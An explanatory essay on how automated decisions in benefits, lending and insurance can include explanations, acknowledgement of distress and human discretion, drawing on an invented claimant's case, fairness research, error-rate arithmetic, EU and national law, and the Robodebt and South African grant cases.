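# Building explanation, acknowledgement of distress and human discretion into automated decisions

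## What automation changes for the person on the receiving end

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person, wholly or largely by itself. Benefit agencies use such software to grant and stop payments, banks use it to screen loan applications, and insurers use it to sort claims. Many also have software write and send the letter with the result. Organisations automate to save time and money and to make decisions more consistent. People who receive these decisions complain that the letters give no reason they can use, and that they have nobody to tell when the result is wrong or comes at a terrible moment.

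Most proposed remedies involve explanation, acknowledgement or discretion. Explanation means telling the affected person why the organisation decided their case as it did. Acknowledgement means showing, in words or acts, that the organisation recognises how the decision or the process affects that person. Discretion is the authority to depart from the standard outcome because of the facts of a case.

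An invented case shows where explanation, acknowledgement of distress and human discretion can each be missing. Denise is 54, has a lung disease and lives on a disability benefit that the agency reviews every two years. On 3 March the agency's software posts her a review form, due back by 31 March. On 19 March, with the form half finished, she is taken to hospital with pneumonia. On 1 April the software finds no form, stops her payment and prints a letter saying "We did not receive your review form by 31 March. Your benefit has ended." Denise comes home and reads it on 9 April, six days before her rent is due. She rings the number on the letter and waits fifty minutes to reach a call handler, who can see that her benefit has ended but can't change it. He tells her to ask for a review in writing.

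A caseworker, meaning a member of staff who handles individual cases and can act on them, could have noticed on 1 April that Denise had returned every form for eight years but not this one, and rung to ask why. Her sister would have answered and mentioned the hospital. The caseworker could then have made an exception by accepting a late form and leaving the payment running. If he had already stopped the payment, he could have explained which rule he had applied and what Denise should send him to restart it. He could also have said he was sorry she had come home to that letter.

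None of this is certain, since he might have had four hundred files on his desk and stopped the payment without looking up. But the automated process has no step where any of it could happen, and the one member of staff Denise reaches has no power to act.

### What each kind of system can report

How much the agency could tell Denise depends on what kind of software stopped the payment. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five classes, from hand-coded rules to agents that act on their own, and separates them wherever a technical difference changes what a citizen or an auditor can do. For the person reading the letter, a coarser division into fixed rules, statistical scores and language models is enough.

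Fixed rules are the easiest to report on. If a programmer wrote "if no form by the due date, stop payment", a log can show that this line ran, when, and on what data. The log can't show whether the rule was a good idea, or whether the programmer got the law right. Rystrøm and colleagues cite the benefit-eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California, whose failures typically came from wrongly coded rules or from code that distorted policy. The log also can't include anything the database has no field for, so if there is no field for "in hospital", no report from the system will mention it. Rules also accumulate, and although each may be easy to read, no one can understand how several thousand of them interact.

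A statistical score comes from a model that has learned from past cases how strongly various facts are associated with an outcome. Suppose the agency scored claimants on the chance that they still qualified and stopped the claims of anyone below a cut-off. If the model were simple, the agency could report the weight given to each fact. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for risk of child abuse or neglect using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability, and auditors can see which facts raise the score. With a deep neural network, even experts can't read the logic, so any explanation the agency sends is an approximation worked out afterwards. In both cases the score describes people whose records resemble Denise's, and the agency can't cite a fact about her as a reason for the score if the model never received it.

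A language model, which learns to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text, will write a fluent reason for any decision on request, but that reason may have little to do with how the decision was made. Researchers can check by asking the model what change to the case would have flipped its answer, making that change, and running the case again. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a trade-off between changes that flip the answer and changes small enough to be informative. Without further guidance, the models offered trivial changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) is more encouraging, since larger models were better at naming edits that altered their own decisions. It also found that prompting could make the explanations look more convincing without making them more faithful. This is a problem in a system that writes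 to the public, because Denise can't tell from a well-written letter whether the reason it gives is the real one.

### Discretion, and what it costs

The caseworker who rang Denise's house was using discretion. The standard account of how officials use it comes from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, whose *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969) discusses police officers, teachers and lower-court judges. He defined street-level bureaucrats as public employees who deal with citizens constantly, have considerable independence in their work, and can affect those citizens' lives considerably. They tend to work with too little time and information, and sometimes under threat. They also face conflicting expectations, because the public wants them to treat everybody alike and to treat each case on its merits.

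Lipsky (1980) argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* that the daily choices of frontline staff make up the policy in practice, and that rules can't eliminate those choices. Some situations are too complicated to reduce to a programmed format. Others require staff to respond to the human side of the situation, because society wants "compassion for special circumstances" from its agencies as well as impartiality. Discretion also supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker.

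The same book also gives many examples of discretion harming people. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to integrate its projects, adopted a rule designed to take choice away from staff. They were to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and move anyone who refused to the bottom of the list. Staff who wanted to protect their traditional clientele of elderly, poor white tenants got round the rule by coaching favoured applicants on how to count as emergencies, mislaying other people's files and failing to report vacancies. Lipsky's earlier paper cites studies in which police went easier on offenders who seemed penitent and harder on those who showed disrespect. A claimant who is frightened and short-tempered on the phone might reasonably worry about being treated more harshly for it.

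Delay also burdens the people least able to cope with it. In one legal services programme that Lipsky describes, about 40 percent of eligible clients with an appointment for the following week never came. Boston housing inspectors could drop a complaint after finding nobody home on three visits, and the way they scheduled visits made that more likely. Problems like Denise's missed form existed in paper-based systems long before automation.

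Human decisions can also be inconsistent. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. One American participant described ringing a credit card company at eleven and again at one and getting two different answers. She and another participant saw this partly as a point in favour of humans, since customers can call again and may get a better answer, though that helps less if they don't know to try.

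Lipsky saw that these faults and the kindness have the same source. A worker could respond flexibly to almost any single client, but doing so for too many would leave the worker unable to do it at all. So the caseworker in Denise's story is considerate partly because of a light caseload. Lipsky still rejected handing such decisions to machines.

Bovens and Zouridis (2002) observed in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that street-level officials had vanished from some large agencies, and that system analysts and software designers had become the key actors. On this account, discretion moves to the people who design the system. A designer who decides that a missing form stops a payment makes that decision once for every claimant, without meeting any of them. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts from averaged income, shows how many people one such choice can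 affect.

### The parts of perceived fairness

Denise could lose her benefit and still think the agency had treated her fairly, or get it back and still feel wronged. Psychologists who study fairness divide it into four parts. Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013) call them distributive justice (whether the outcome is equitable), procedural justice (whether the process is consistent, accurate, unbiased and open to the person's input), informational justice (how adequately the decision-maker explains things) and interpersonal justice (how respectfully the decision-maker behaves). They credit John Thibaut and Laurens Walker's 1975 work, among others, with the idea that procedure matters, including having a say.

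*Justice at the millennium* (2001), a meta-analysis of 183 studies, found that the parts were moderately to highly related, but that each contributed separately to how fair people judged their treatment to be. It mostly tracked workplace outcomes, such as job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. The effect sizes may be different for benefit claimants, who can't switch to another provider the way an employee can change jobs.

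The psychologist Tom Tyler's work on why people accept authority is closer to Denise's position. As Abiri (2026) reports it in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, people accept even adverse decisions more readily when the authority gives explanations they can follow and that signal it is neutral, lets them be heard and respects them. Abiri concludes that accuracy alone won't make automated authority acceptable to the people subject to it, because a correct decision without reasons they can understand still looks arbitrary to them.

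Denise's agency was consistent, which is part of a fair procedure, because the software treated her exactly as it treats everyone. But she had no chance to speak before the money stopped. The letter gave one true fact but didn't tell her how to get the money restored, and nothing in it showed that anyone had thought about who would be reading it. She has also lost income for which she probably still qualifies.

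All of these measure perception, so they are risky design targets. An agency might well improve its ratings by rewriting the letter in a warmer tone without changing the rule.

### Three uses of an explanation

Software projects usually start with the informational part, called explainability. But people want explanations for different purposes, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes three: justification, recourse and contestability.

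Justification concerns whether the agency should be using this rule or model on anybody. Denise can't settle that herself, because it takes error rates, audits and a record of how the agency chose the rule. Huang and Grote hold the developers and the organisation responsible for producing these. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of public-sector AI, similarly distinguishes accepting one decision from justifying the deployment. The study adds that where individuals have no way to contest a decision, an explanation of the system can still help a group challenge the policy behind it.

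Recourse is the ability to get a different decision in future by changing something. It is usually offered through a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) made the method popular, and part of its appeal is that an organisation can produce an explanation without exposing the inside of its model. In Denise's case, the explanation would be that her payment would have continued if the form had arrived by 31 March. This is true, short and easy to produce, but the only change it suggests is sending the form on time, and it takes no account of her pneumonia.

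Contestability is the ability to show that a past decision was wrong and have it revoked. European data protection law already gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, but that right is hard to use without information to support a challenge. Huang and Grote say the person needs enough information to show a serious possibility of error and trigger a review by someone with authority to change the decision. They also note that recourse and contestability require different facts. Advice about next time has to concern things the person can change, such as work experience, while a discrimination complaint depends on things she can't, such as race or age. One counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes, and an organisation that chooses which one to send has an incentive to choose the one less likely to support a challenge.

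Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make the idea of a wrong decision precise. Let *y* be the fact the agency cares about: 1 if Denise still qualifies, 0 if she doesn't. The agency can't observe *y* directly, so it relies on measured features *x*, and the decision those features warrant is to pay whenever the probability that *y* = 1, given *x*, exceeds some threshold. In practice the agency has only an estimate of that probability, and only the values in its own records. Three sorts of evidence can therefore overturn the result:

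- a recorded value is false, and correcting it would change the decision;
- equally well-supported models disagree about this person, which the authors call predictive multiplicity;
- the records are accurate but omit a fact that would reverse the decision, which they call neglected overruling evidence.

Denise's hospital records belong under the last heading because they explain the missing form and show that she is still ill. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the standard explanation tools don't provide such grounds, because they test how the model behaves near the recorded values and at best reveal an error there. Their framework was built for predictive models rather than fixed rules, but treating a missing form as a sign that someone no longer qualifies is itself a crude prediction.

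But if the regulations require the form on time whatever the reason, the agency has made no mistake under its own rules, and Denise is asking somebody to bend them. Woodruff and colleagues call this negotiability, meaning a request to go beyond the established criteria without claiming that the data or the decision was incorrect. A participant who worked in social housing said that a chatbot could answer "How do I pay my rent?", but a tenant who began "I can't pay my rent because" would always need a human.

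### The dispute

Many people who build or study these systems would disagree with that "always". They see explanation and acknowledgement as features that a team can design and test like any others. Because an explanation is information, the team can check whether it matches how the system decided, and whether readers understand it and can act on it. The team can build acknowledgement into the process as well as the wording, by having the system ask about hospital stays, wait a fortnight before stopping the money, and send a letter that recognises what losing it means. If people feel as well understood by a machine's words as by a person's, as some studies of empathy from AI suggest, supporters of this view see no reason to withhold those words. They can also cite Lipsky as evidence that only some claimants had a kind caseworker, and only on some days, and argue that a good letter can go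 to all of them.

The opposing view is that explanation and acknowledgement both need a person who is answerable and able to care. On this view, explaining a decision means taking responsibility for it. Denise has to be able to reply "but I was in hospital" to someone who can take that in, change the result, and answer for it if he refuses. Acknowledgement depends even more on who gives it. "I'm sorry" means something because the person saying it has taken in what happened and might act differently as a result. Software that prints the words has not taken in anything. This side can also cite Lipsky on the situations no format can anticipate. If a field is added for hospital stays, the next claimant will have missed the deadline because of a funeral or an eviction.

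The workshops give the second view some support. Participants described AI as rigid and emotionless, and one Finnish participant wanted "someone who explains it empathically, not just the machine". But they were discussing hypothetical systems in late 2019, before most people had talked to a language model. Woodruff and colleagues thought the description probably fitted the systems of the day but might not fit later ones designed to be flexible and empathetic. Many participants were also content to let a machine handle simple matters, such as a parking fine, without an explanation.

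The two sides disagree less about answerability than they seem to. The call handler was a person, but he couldn't help Denise because he couldn't reopen her case. A designer can include in the letter a way to reach someone who can. The harder disagreement is about whether acknowledgement matters because of its effect on Denise, which a trial can measure, or because someone is actually sorry.

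## Choosing which decisions a person must make

Whether Denise ever speaks to someone who can reopen her case depends on how her agency divided decisions between software and staff before launch. An agency can easily make this choice by accident, by automating whichever decisions its old computer system already held data on.

To choose deliberately, the team starts by listing every point at which the system changes what someone receives, owes or has to do. The team is most likely to miss steps that look like routine administration. Denise's agency would certainly have listed "decide whether the claimant still qualifies". But "stop payment if no form arrives" may have been part of a mailing schedule, although it had the same effect on Denise as a refusal. The team can find most of these steps by asking what happens at each stage if the person does nothing.

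The team then sorts the list by how much judgement each rule requires, how bad and how reversible a mistake would be, and whether the outcome is a grant or a refusal.

### Sorting the list

A clerk can apply some rules with a calendar and a calculator. Other rules contain words such as "reasonable" or "good cause", and somebody has to decide what those words mean for each claimant. One rough test is to have five experienced caseworkers separately decide the same thirty old cases from the files. If they nearly always agree, software can probably apply the rule. But all five might wrongly stop Denise's payment because her file contains no form. The thirty cases should include some in which the agency later reversed its decision, so that the team can see which facts were missing from the files.

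A rule that needs no judgement to apply can still do harm. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that denies benefits to anyone continuously unemployed for more than six months. It looks neutral, but it may exclude women on maternity leave.

Denise's agency can restart her payment and send the arrears, so it might call its mistake reversible. But she reads the letter six days before her rent is due, and her landlord may not wait for a review. An agency can better judge whether a mistake is reversible by comparing how long it needs to correct it with how long the person can manage without the money.

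An agency finds wrong grants only by checking, because people who get money by mistake have little reason to report it. Those who wrongly lose money have every reason to complain, but may be too ill or discouraged to do so. Wrong grants can also harm claimants, since the agency may want the money back two years later.

For Denise's agency, the sorted list might look like this:

| Decision | Judgement required | Cost of a mistake | Who decides |
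|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate the weekly amount once the claimant qualifies | None | Usually small and easy to correct | Software |
| Accept a form up to 14 days late | None, once the agency has set the limit | A fortnight's payment at most | Software |
| Stop payment because no form came | A lot, if the rule excuses people with good cause | Lost income, possibly a lost home | Caseworker |
| Decide whether an illness still meets the test | A lot | The same | Caseworker, though software might renew the clearest cases |
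| Demand repayment | Some | A debt the person may not owe | Caseworker |

### Four ways to share the work

The cheapest design automates every decision and offers a review to anyone who asks. It is fast, treats identical records identically, and needs staff only for disputed results. That may be enough for a parking fine, but Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the risk when more is at stake. From 2016 the system asked people to explain any gap between their reported earnings and the averaged figure, and commonly raised a debt if they didn't. The design relies on people to notice a mistake, understand it and object in time. Managers may take a low number of reviews as a sign that the system is working, when it could equally mean that people have given up. A high success rate among those who do ask for a review is a better warning sign.

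Alternatively, the software can decide the cases it handles well and refer the uncertain ones to a caseworker before anyone decides them. Since 2017, German tax offices have been able to let software issue income tax assessments unless something in the case calls for an official, such as an entry in a free-text box on the return. A taxpayer can therefore get a person to look at an unusual situation without relying on the software to detect it. Signs of distress can also trigger a referral, though this brings its own problems. Referral directs staff time to where it should do the most good, but only if the system can identify the hard cases. Staff who see only hard cases may also lose their sense of what an ordinary one looks like.

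A third design lets software approve requests but leaves every refusal to staff. Several US states now require something like it in health insurance. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and requires a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make that decision. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually. In 2018, Canada's immigration department began using a model to approve the eligibility part of routine visitor visa applications, while leaving refusals to officers.

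This design protects the people with most to lose, and it works even when the software fails to flag a hard case. It has two less obvious drawbacks. People the software approves get an answer at once while everyone else waits, so a biased model can discriminate through delay without refusing anybody. Caseworkers who know that the software approved none of the files they receive may also start to expect a refusal.

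Finally, staff can make every decision with the software's advice. In Allegheny County, for example, call screeners receive a child welfare score and decide whether to investigate. A caseworker can weigh facts that aren't in any database, and someone is always accountable for the result. This design is also the most expensive, and it is a weaker safeguard than it looks if staff simply follow the score. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that people often can't provide the oversight such policies expect of them.

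An agency can use different designs for different decisions. Denise's agency could calculate amounts automatically, refer doubtful renewals to a person, and never let software stop a payment.

### What referral gains, and when it fails

Suppose an agency decides 10,000 cases a year. Its software is right on 99 percent of the 8,000 clear cases and 85 percent of the 2,000 hard ones. If no person reviews its decisions, the software makes 80 errors on the clear cases and 300 on the hard ones, or 380 in all.

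Now the agency refers the hard cases to staff, who are right 92 percent of the time. They make 160 errors, so total errors fall to 240. At 40 minutes a case, the work takes 1,333 hours, which is most of a year for one full-time caseworker. Avoiding each error therefore takes about nine and a half hours of staff time.

Sending every case to staff would take 6,667 hours and might well give worse results. If staff were right on 98 percent of the clear cases, they would make 160 errors on those and another 160 on the hard ones, or 320 in total. People get bored and misread dates, so the software may be better on easy cases.

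These figures assume that the software can identify the hard cases. It usually does this by using the probability it assigns to its own answer, and refers any case below a cut-off to a person. But a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, particularly when the decisive fact isn't in the record. Denise's case would have looked very clear, since the date had passed and there was no form.

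Suppose the software classifies 600 of the 2,000 hard cases as clear and decides only 70 percent of them correctly. No caseworker sees the resulting 180 errors. Staff decide the other 1,400 hard cases and make 112 errors. With the 80 errors on the cases that really are clear, the total is 372.

| Arrangement | Cases sent to staff | Staff hours | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides everything | 0 | 0 | 380 |
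| Referral, all hard cases recognised | 2,000 | 1,333 | 240 |
| Referral, 600 hard cases mistaken for clear | 1,400 | 933 | 372 |
| Staff decide everything | 10,000 | 6,667 | 320 |

The agency has spent 933 hours to avoid eight errors. The software would have got about 91 percent of the referred cases right anyway, so the staff had few errors to correct, and most of the mistakes they could have caught went through without review. This example is deliberately bad. If the software had mistaken 500 hard cases for clear ones at random, and was right on 85 percent of them as usual, the total would be 275 errors for 1,000 hours, which still looks worthwhile.

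The agency can find out which situation it is in by having staff decide a random sample of the cases that the software did not refer. In the bad situation, 260 of those 8,600 decisions are wrong, or 3 percent, when the agency expects 1 percent. A sample of 400 would contain about twelve errors instead of four. The staff have to decide without seeing the software's answer and contact the person affected, because someone who reads the same incomplete record will probably repeat the same mistake.

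Lowering the cut-off has limited benefit because the damaging errors are among the cases where the software is most confident. It is safer to refer some kinds of decision to staff whatever the probability. If 3,000 of the 10,000 cases would end in a refusal, referring all of them would take 2,000 hours, and staff would then decide the cases where the software was confident but wrong as well as the doubtful ones.

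### What the law allows in late 2026

The law may prevent an agency from choosing the design that performs best. In the European Union, the main limit is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a social benefit or an online loan application. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can also demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to health data and other sensitive information.

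Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European regulators wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review", so an organisation can't avoid the article by paying someone to approve every score. But Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review afterwards.

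The EU's Court of Justice widened the scope of Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. SCHUFA produced credit scores, and lenders used them to decide whom to lend to. The court held that a score can itself be an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it, so a company that only sells scores can fall under Article 22. The ruling also suggests that a caseworker's signature may not be enough to take the fourth design outside the article.

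In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package called the digital omnibus. Regulators read the present article as a prohibition with exceptions, whereas the Commission's version would state when organisations may decide by automated means alone. It would also let them use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The EU's data protection authorities want to keep the prohibition, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. An early compromise among member states apparently dropped the change of structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi. The change to the contract exception was still in a June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026),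 where it appears in a recital, or explanatory paragraph. That change would matter a good deal to lenders and insurers, who currently have to show that automation is necessary, but very little to a benefit agency that relies on legislation.

None of this is law yet. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament has one too. Four days later, Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that Parliament had no position and faced more than 1,000 amendments. In the meantime, organisations have to follow Article 22 as it stands.

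The United Kingdom loosened its rules on 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Organisations may now generally make significant automated decisions if they tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data. A British lender can therefore usually automate all its decisions and offer review on request, while an agency that assesses disability from medical records has to meet stricter conditions. It is less clear whether the stricter conditions would cover a payment that stopped because a form was missing.

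Finland and Germany restrict the automation of decisions that involve discretion. Under rules that Finland adopted in 2023, an authority may automate a case only if it has determined beforehand that nothing in the case needs individual judgement, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The system must also follow rules that people wrote in advance, which excludes models that learn their own rules. Germany's general rule, from 2017, allows a fully automated administrative decision only where legislation permits it and the authority has no discretion and no latitude in assessing the facts. The authority must also take account of relevant facts that the person raises and the automated process would miss. German social benefits come under a separate code with a looser test, which allows automation unless something in the case gives a reason for an official to handle it.

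This is a sensible place to draw the line, but a government that wants to automate more decisions can lawfully do so by removing exceptions from its regulations. If the regulations let Denise's agency excuse a late form for good cause, a person has to exercise that discretion, so the software can't stop her payment alone. Without that exception, the software could stop it, and people like Denise would be worse off.

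### A human decision or a good one

The legal scholar Aziz Huq thinks people should insist on better decisions, from humans or machines, instead of a right to a human decision. *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) reports that he examines several justifications for a right to a human decision and finds each inadequate: that it would make decisions more accurate overall, that people need it to take part and receive reasons, that machine decisions are too poorly reasoned or too little tailored to the individual, and that machine decisions harm third parties. The article adds that the public's preference for human decisions may fade in time.

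Huq would have courts enforce a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. In statistics, a model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, about 30 percent of the people it gives a 30 percent chance of qualifying do qualify. The figures above give him some support, because a right to a human decision in all 10,000 cases would mean 80 more errors than a referral system that works.

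Calibration on its own is a weak guarantee, though. Suppose 1,000 claimants miss the deadline and 300 of them still qualify. A model that gives each claimant a 30 percent chance of qualifying is perfectly calibrated, but an agency that uses it with a 50 percent cut-off will stop all 1,000 payments. If the agency also asks about hospital stays, the model might give 200 people a 70 percent chance and the other 800 a 20 percent chance. Now 140 people who qualify keep their payments. Both models are perfectly calibrated, so calibration doesn't settle how much an agency has to find out about someone before it acts. Huq presumably wants more than calibration alone, and he could fairly reply that the remedy here was to ask a better question, which required no human involvement.

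*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) addresses this gap more directly by rejecting the presumption that a rule suits a particular person because it is accurate on average. It argues that a decision-maker should first take care to rule out that the person is an exception, and take more care when the potential harm is greater. Whether a rule meets this standard depends on how individualised it is, how uncertain its result is and how much harm it could do. Denise's agency does badly on all three because it stopped her whole income based on one fact, her late form, which has many possible explanations. But individual treatment doesn't always require a human. The agency might meet the standard just by texting her to ask why the form was late.

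Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* sets out Huq's case against individual appeals with an example about school grades. If most objections come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low grades, and fallible human reviewers raise some of those grades, the appeals add errors. The article concludes that review should focus on how the whole tool performs. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to checks on the system.

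Let *p* be the share of appealed decisions that are wrong, and *a* the share of appeals that reviewers judge correctly. For every 100 appeals, reviewers correct 100 × *p* × *a* errors and create 100 × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*) new ones. Appeals therefore reduce the number of errors only if *p* is greater than 1 − *a*. If reviewers are right 92 percent of the time, appeals reduce errors only when more than 8 percent of the appealed decisions are wrong. Under full automation, only 3.8 percent of all decisions are wrong, so if people appealed at random, Huq would be correct and the total number of errors would rise.

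But people don't appeal at random, and an explanation that lets them recognise a mistake should raise *p*. The calculation also counts every error equally. Suppose only refusals are appealed, and wrongly refusing someone is five times as bad as wrongly paying them. Then appeals do more good than harm once about 1.7 percent of the appealed refusals are wrong. Huq's point holds for grades, where one student's undeserved rise may take a place from another, but it is much weaker for a benefit that somebody needs for rent.

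System-wide checks do have an advantage in scale. US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of which they class as high-impact, and no court could examine every resulting decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, partly because one audit can cover many decisions. But auditors need to know which decisions were wrong. If they had checked Denise's against the agency's own records, it would have looked correct, because her hospital stay was not on file until she came home and objected. An agency that discourages appeals therefore also weakens its audits.

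Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object on different grounds. They accept that human decisions have flaws, but argue that deciding about people involves emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't equipped to handle. This claim is so broad that it is hard to test, and it seems overstated for a benefit calculation. It is more convincing for rules that call for judgement. An agency can check a model's predictions about whether Denise still has a lung disease against the facts, but somebody has to decide whether pneumonia is a good enough reason for a late form. A model trained on old files could give very well-calibrated predictions of what a typical caseworker would have said, including any habit of being harder on claimants who lose their temper, but that wouldn't show that the caseworkers had been right. An agency can settle some of these questions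 in advance, for instance by ruling that a hospital stay always counts, and software can then apply the answer to everyone. A caseworker still has to judge any reason that nobody has ruled on yet.

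## Getting people's circumstances into the decision

A caseworker can't consider a reason that isn't in the file. Denise's review form has questions about her breathing, medication and doctor, but no space to say that she is in hospital and can't finish it. Adding a space for that wouldn't have helped much, because the form was at home.

An agency can also lose facts that someone has already reported. In data matching, software compares what a claimant said with outside records, such as those of a tax office or a bank, and many systems use the record when the two differ. But the other organisation collected its records for its own purposes. A tax office needs to know what someone earned in a year, and may not need to know that the job ended in December. If the benefit agency spreads that yearly total evenly over the months, the claimant appears to have kept earning after the job ended. Australia's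 Robodebt scheme averaged income this way for hundreds of thousands of people.

### Robodebt

Unemployment and student benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, and claimants report their earnings as they go. From about July 2015, at first as a pilot, until November 2019, the Department of Human Services checked past reports against tax office income figures. It spread the tax figure evenly over a longer period, often the whole financial year. If the average was higher than the reported amount, the software flagged a possible overpayment.

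A warehouse worker, for example, earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year and then loses his job. He claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and gets A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which he earned nothing. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100.

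| | Real income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight | Benefit paid | Benefit due on the averaged income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortnights 1 to 13 | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | Not claiming | Not claiming |
| Fortnights 14 to 26 | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$550 | A$100 |

The agency appears to have overpaid him by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, so it bills him for A$5,850 that he doesn't owe. His income for the year is correct, so rechecking it wouldn't reveal the mistake. Averaging moves wages from fortnights when he wasn't claiming into fortnights when he was, so the error doesn't cancel out over the year.

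Something very similar happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and then stopped to study on a student benefit. Her 2019 test case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful. Peter Whiteford, who analysed official data for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, describes her evidence in The Conversation. He also found that, among claimants with earnings, income was stable over a full year for under 3 percent of those on youth payments, about 5 percent on the main unemployment benefit, and 5 to 10 percent on parenting payments. Among those whose income varied, more than 80 percent had periods when it differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight.

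The department could bill people who agreed that their employer's total was right, as well as those who didn't explain the difference, so the warehouse worker could have answered honestly and still been recorded as owing the money. The scheme also reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, and few people keep payslips from a casual job that long.

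In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), the federal judge who approved the final settlement, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion at least, raised against about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking it from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Beach wrote that there were many documented cases of deaths connected to these debts. The settlement covers people close to the deceased who developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

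It also adds as much as A$548.5 million to the A$112 million the government paid under an earlier settlement in 2021. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. In 2015, ministers expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The royal commission, which reported in July 2023, found that officials had known about the problem before launch. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not fit the legislation, and policy staff warned that the resulting debts might be wrong. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the department assessed income wouldn't change. Tribunals then repeatedly rejected averaged debts, but the department kept using the method on everybody else. The commission called Robodebt "a crude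 and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a verdict the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted in his statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

### When every deposit counts as income

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults with very little income. Since April 2022 people have had to apply online, and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) vets them automatically. It looks for their names in government databases and asks their bank how much money came into their account that month. It refuses anyone who received more than R624.

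Suppose a woman with no income lets her brother, who has no bank account, receive his R700 wages in hers. The bank check shows R700 arriving and she loses the grant. She can't explain on the application form, because it has no space for extra information. If she appeals, the rules bar her from submitting anything that wasn't in her application.

In January 2025, High Court judge Twala (2025) found most of this process unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, since people stay on the tax, student aid and unemployment insurance lists long after they should have come off. The government thought applicants should keep their own entries up to date, which Twala called absurd. He held that income means regular money from work, business or investments, so gifts and other people's wages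 don't count. He also struck down the rules behind the bank and database checks, and ordered SASSA to take applications at its offices and accept new evidence on appeal.

However, he upheld two questions on the form that the applicants wanted removed, one about how people get by and the other about how much money they received last month. An agency may ask about gifts as long as it doesn't treat them as wages.

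It is hard to say how many people the vetting wrongly excluded. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million within a month when the April 2022 rules came in, but those rules also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, so the software can't account for the whole drop. The organisations that brought the case cited a 2021 estimate that the process wrongly rejected 35 percent of eligible people. That estimate was based on how out of date the unemployment records were, and nobody had counted the people affected.

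The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, counsel for SASSA said about 15 million people were on the system and putting humans into the process would cause "administrative paralysis". He admitted that old data could exclude people wrongly, but said they could appeal and have it corrected. The Treasury's counsel said raising the grant and the income limit would cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year.

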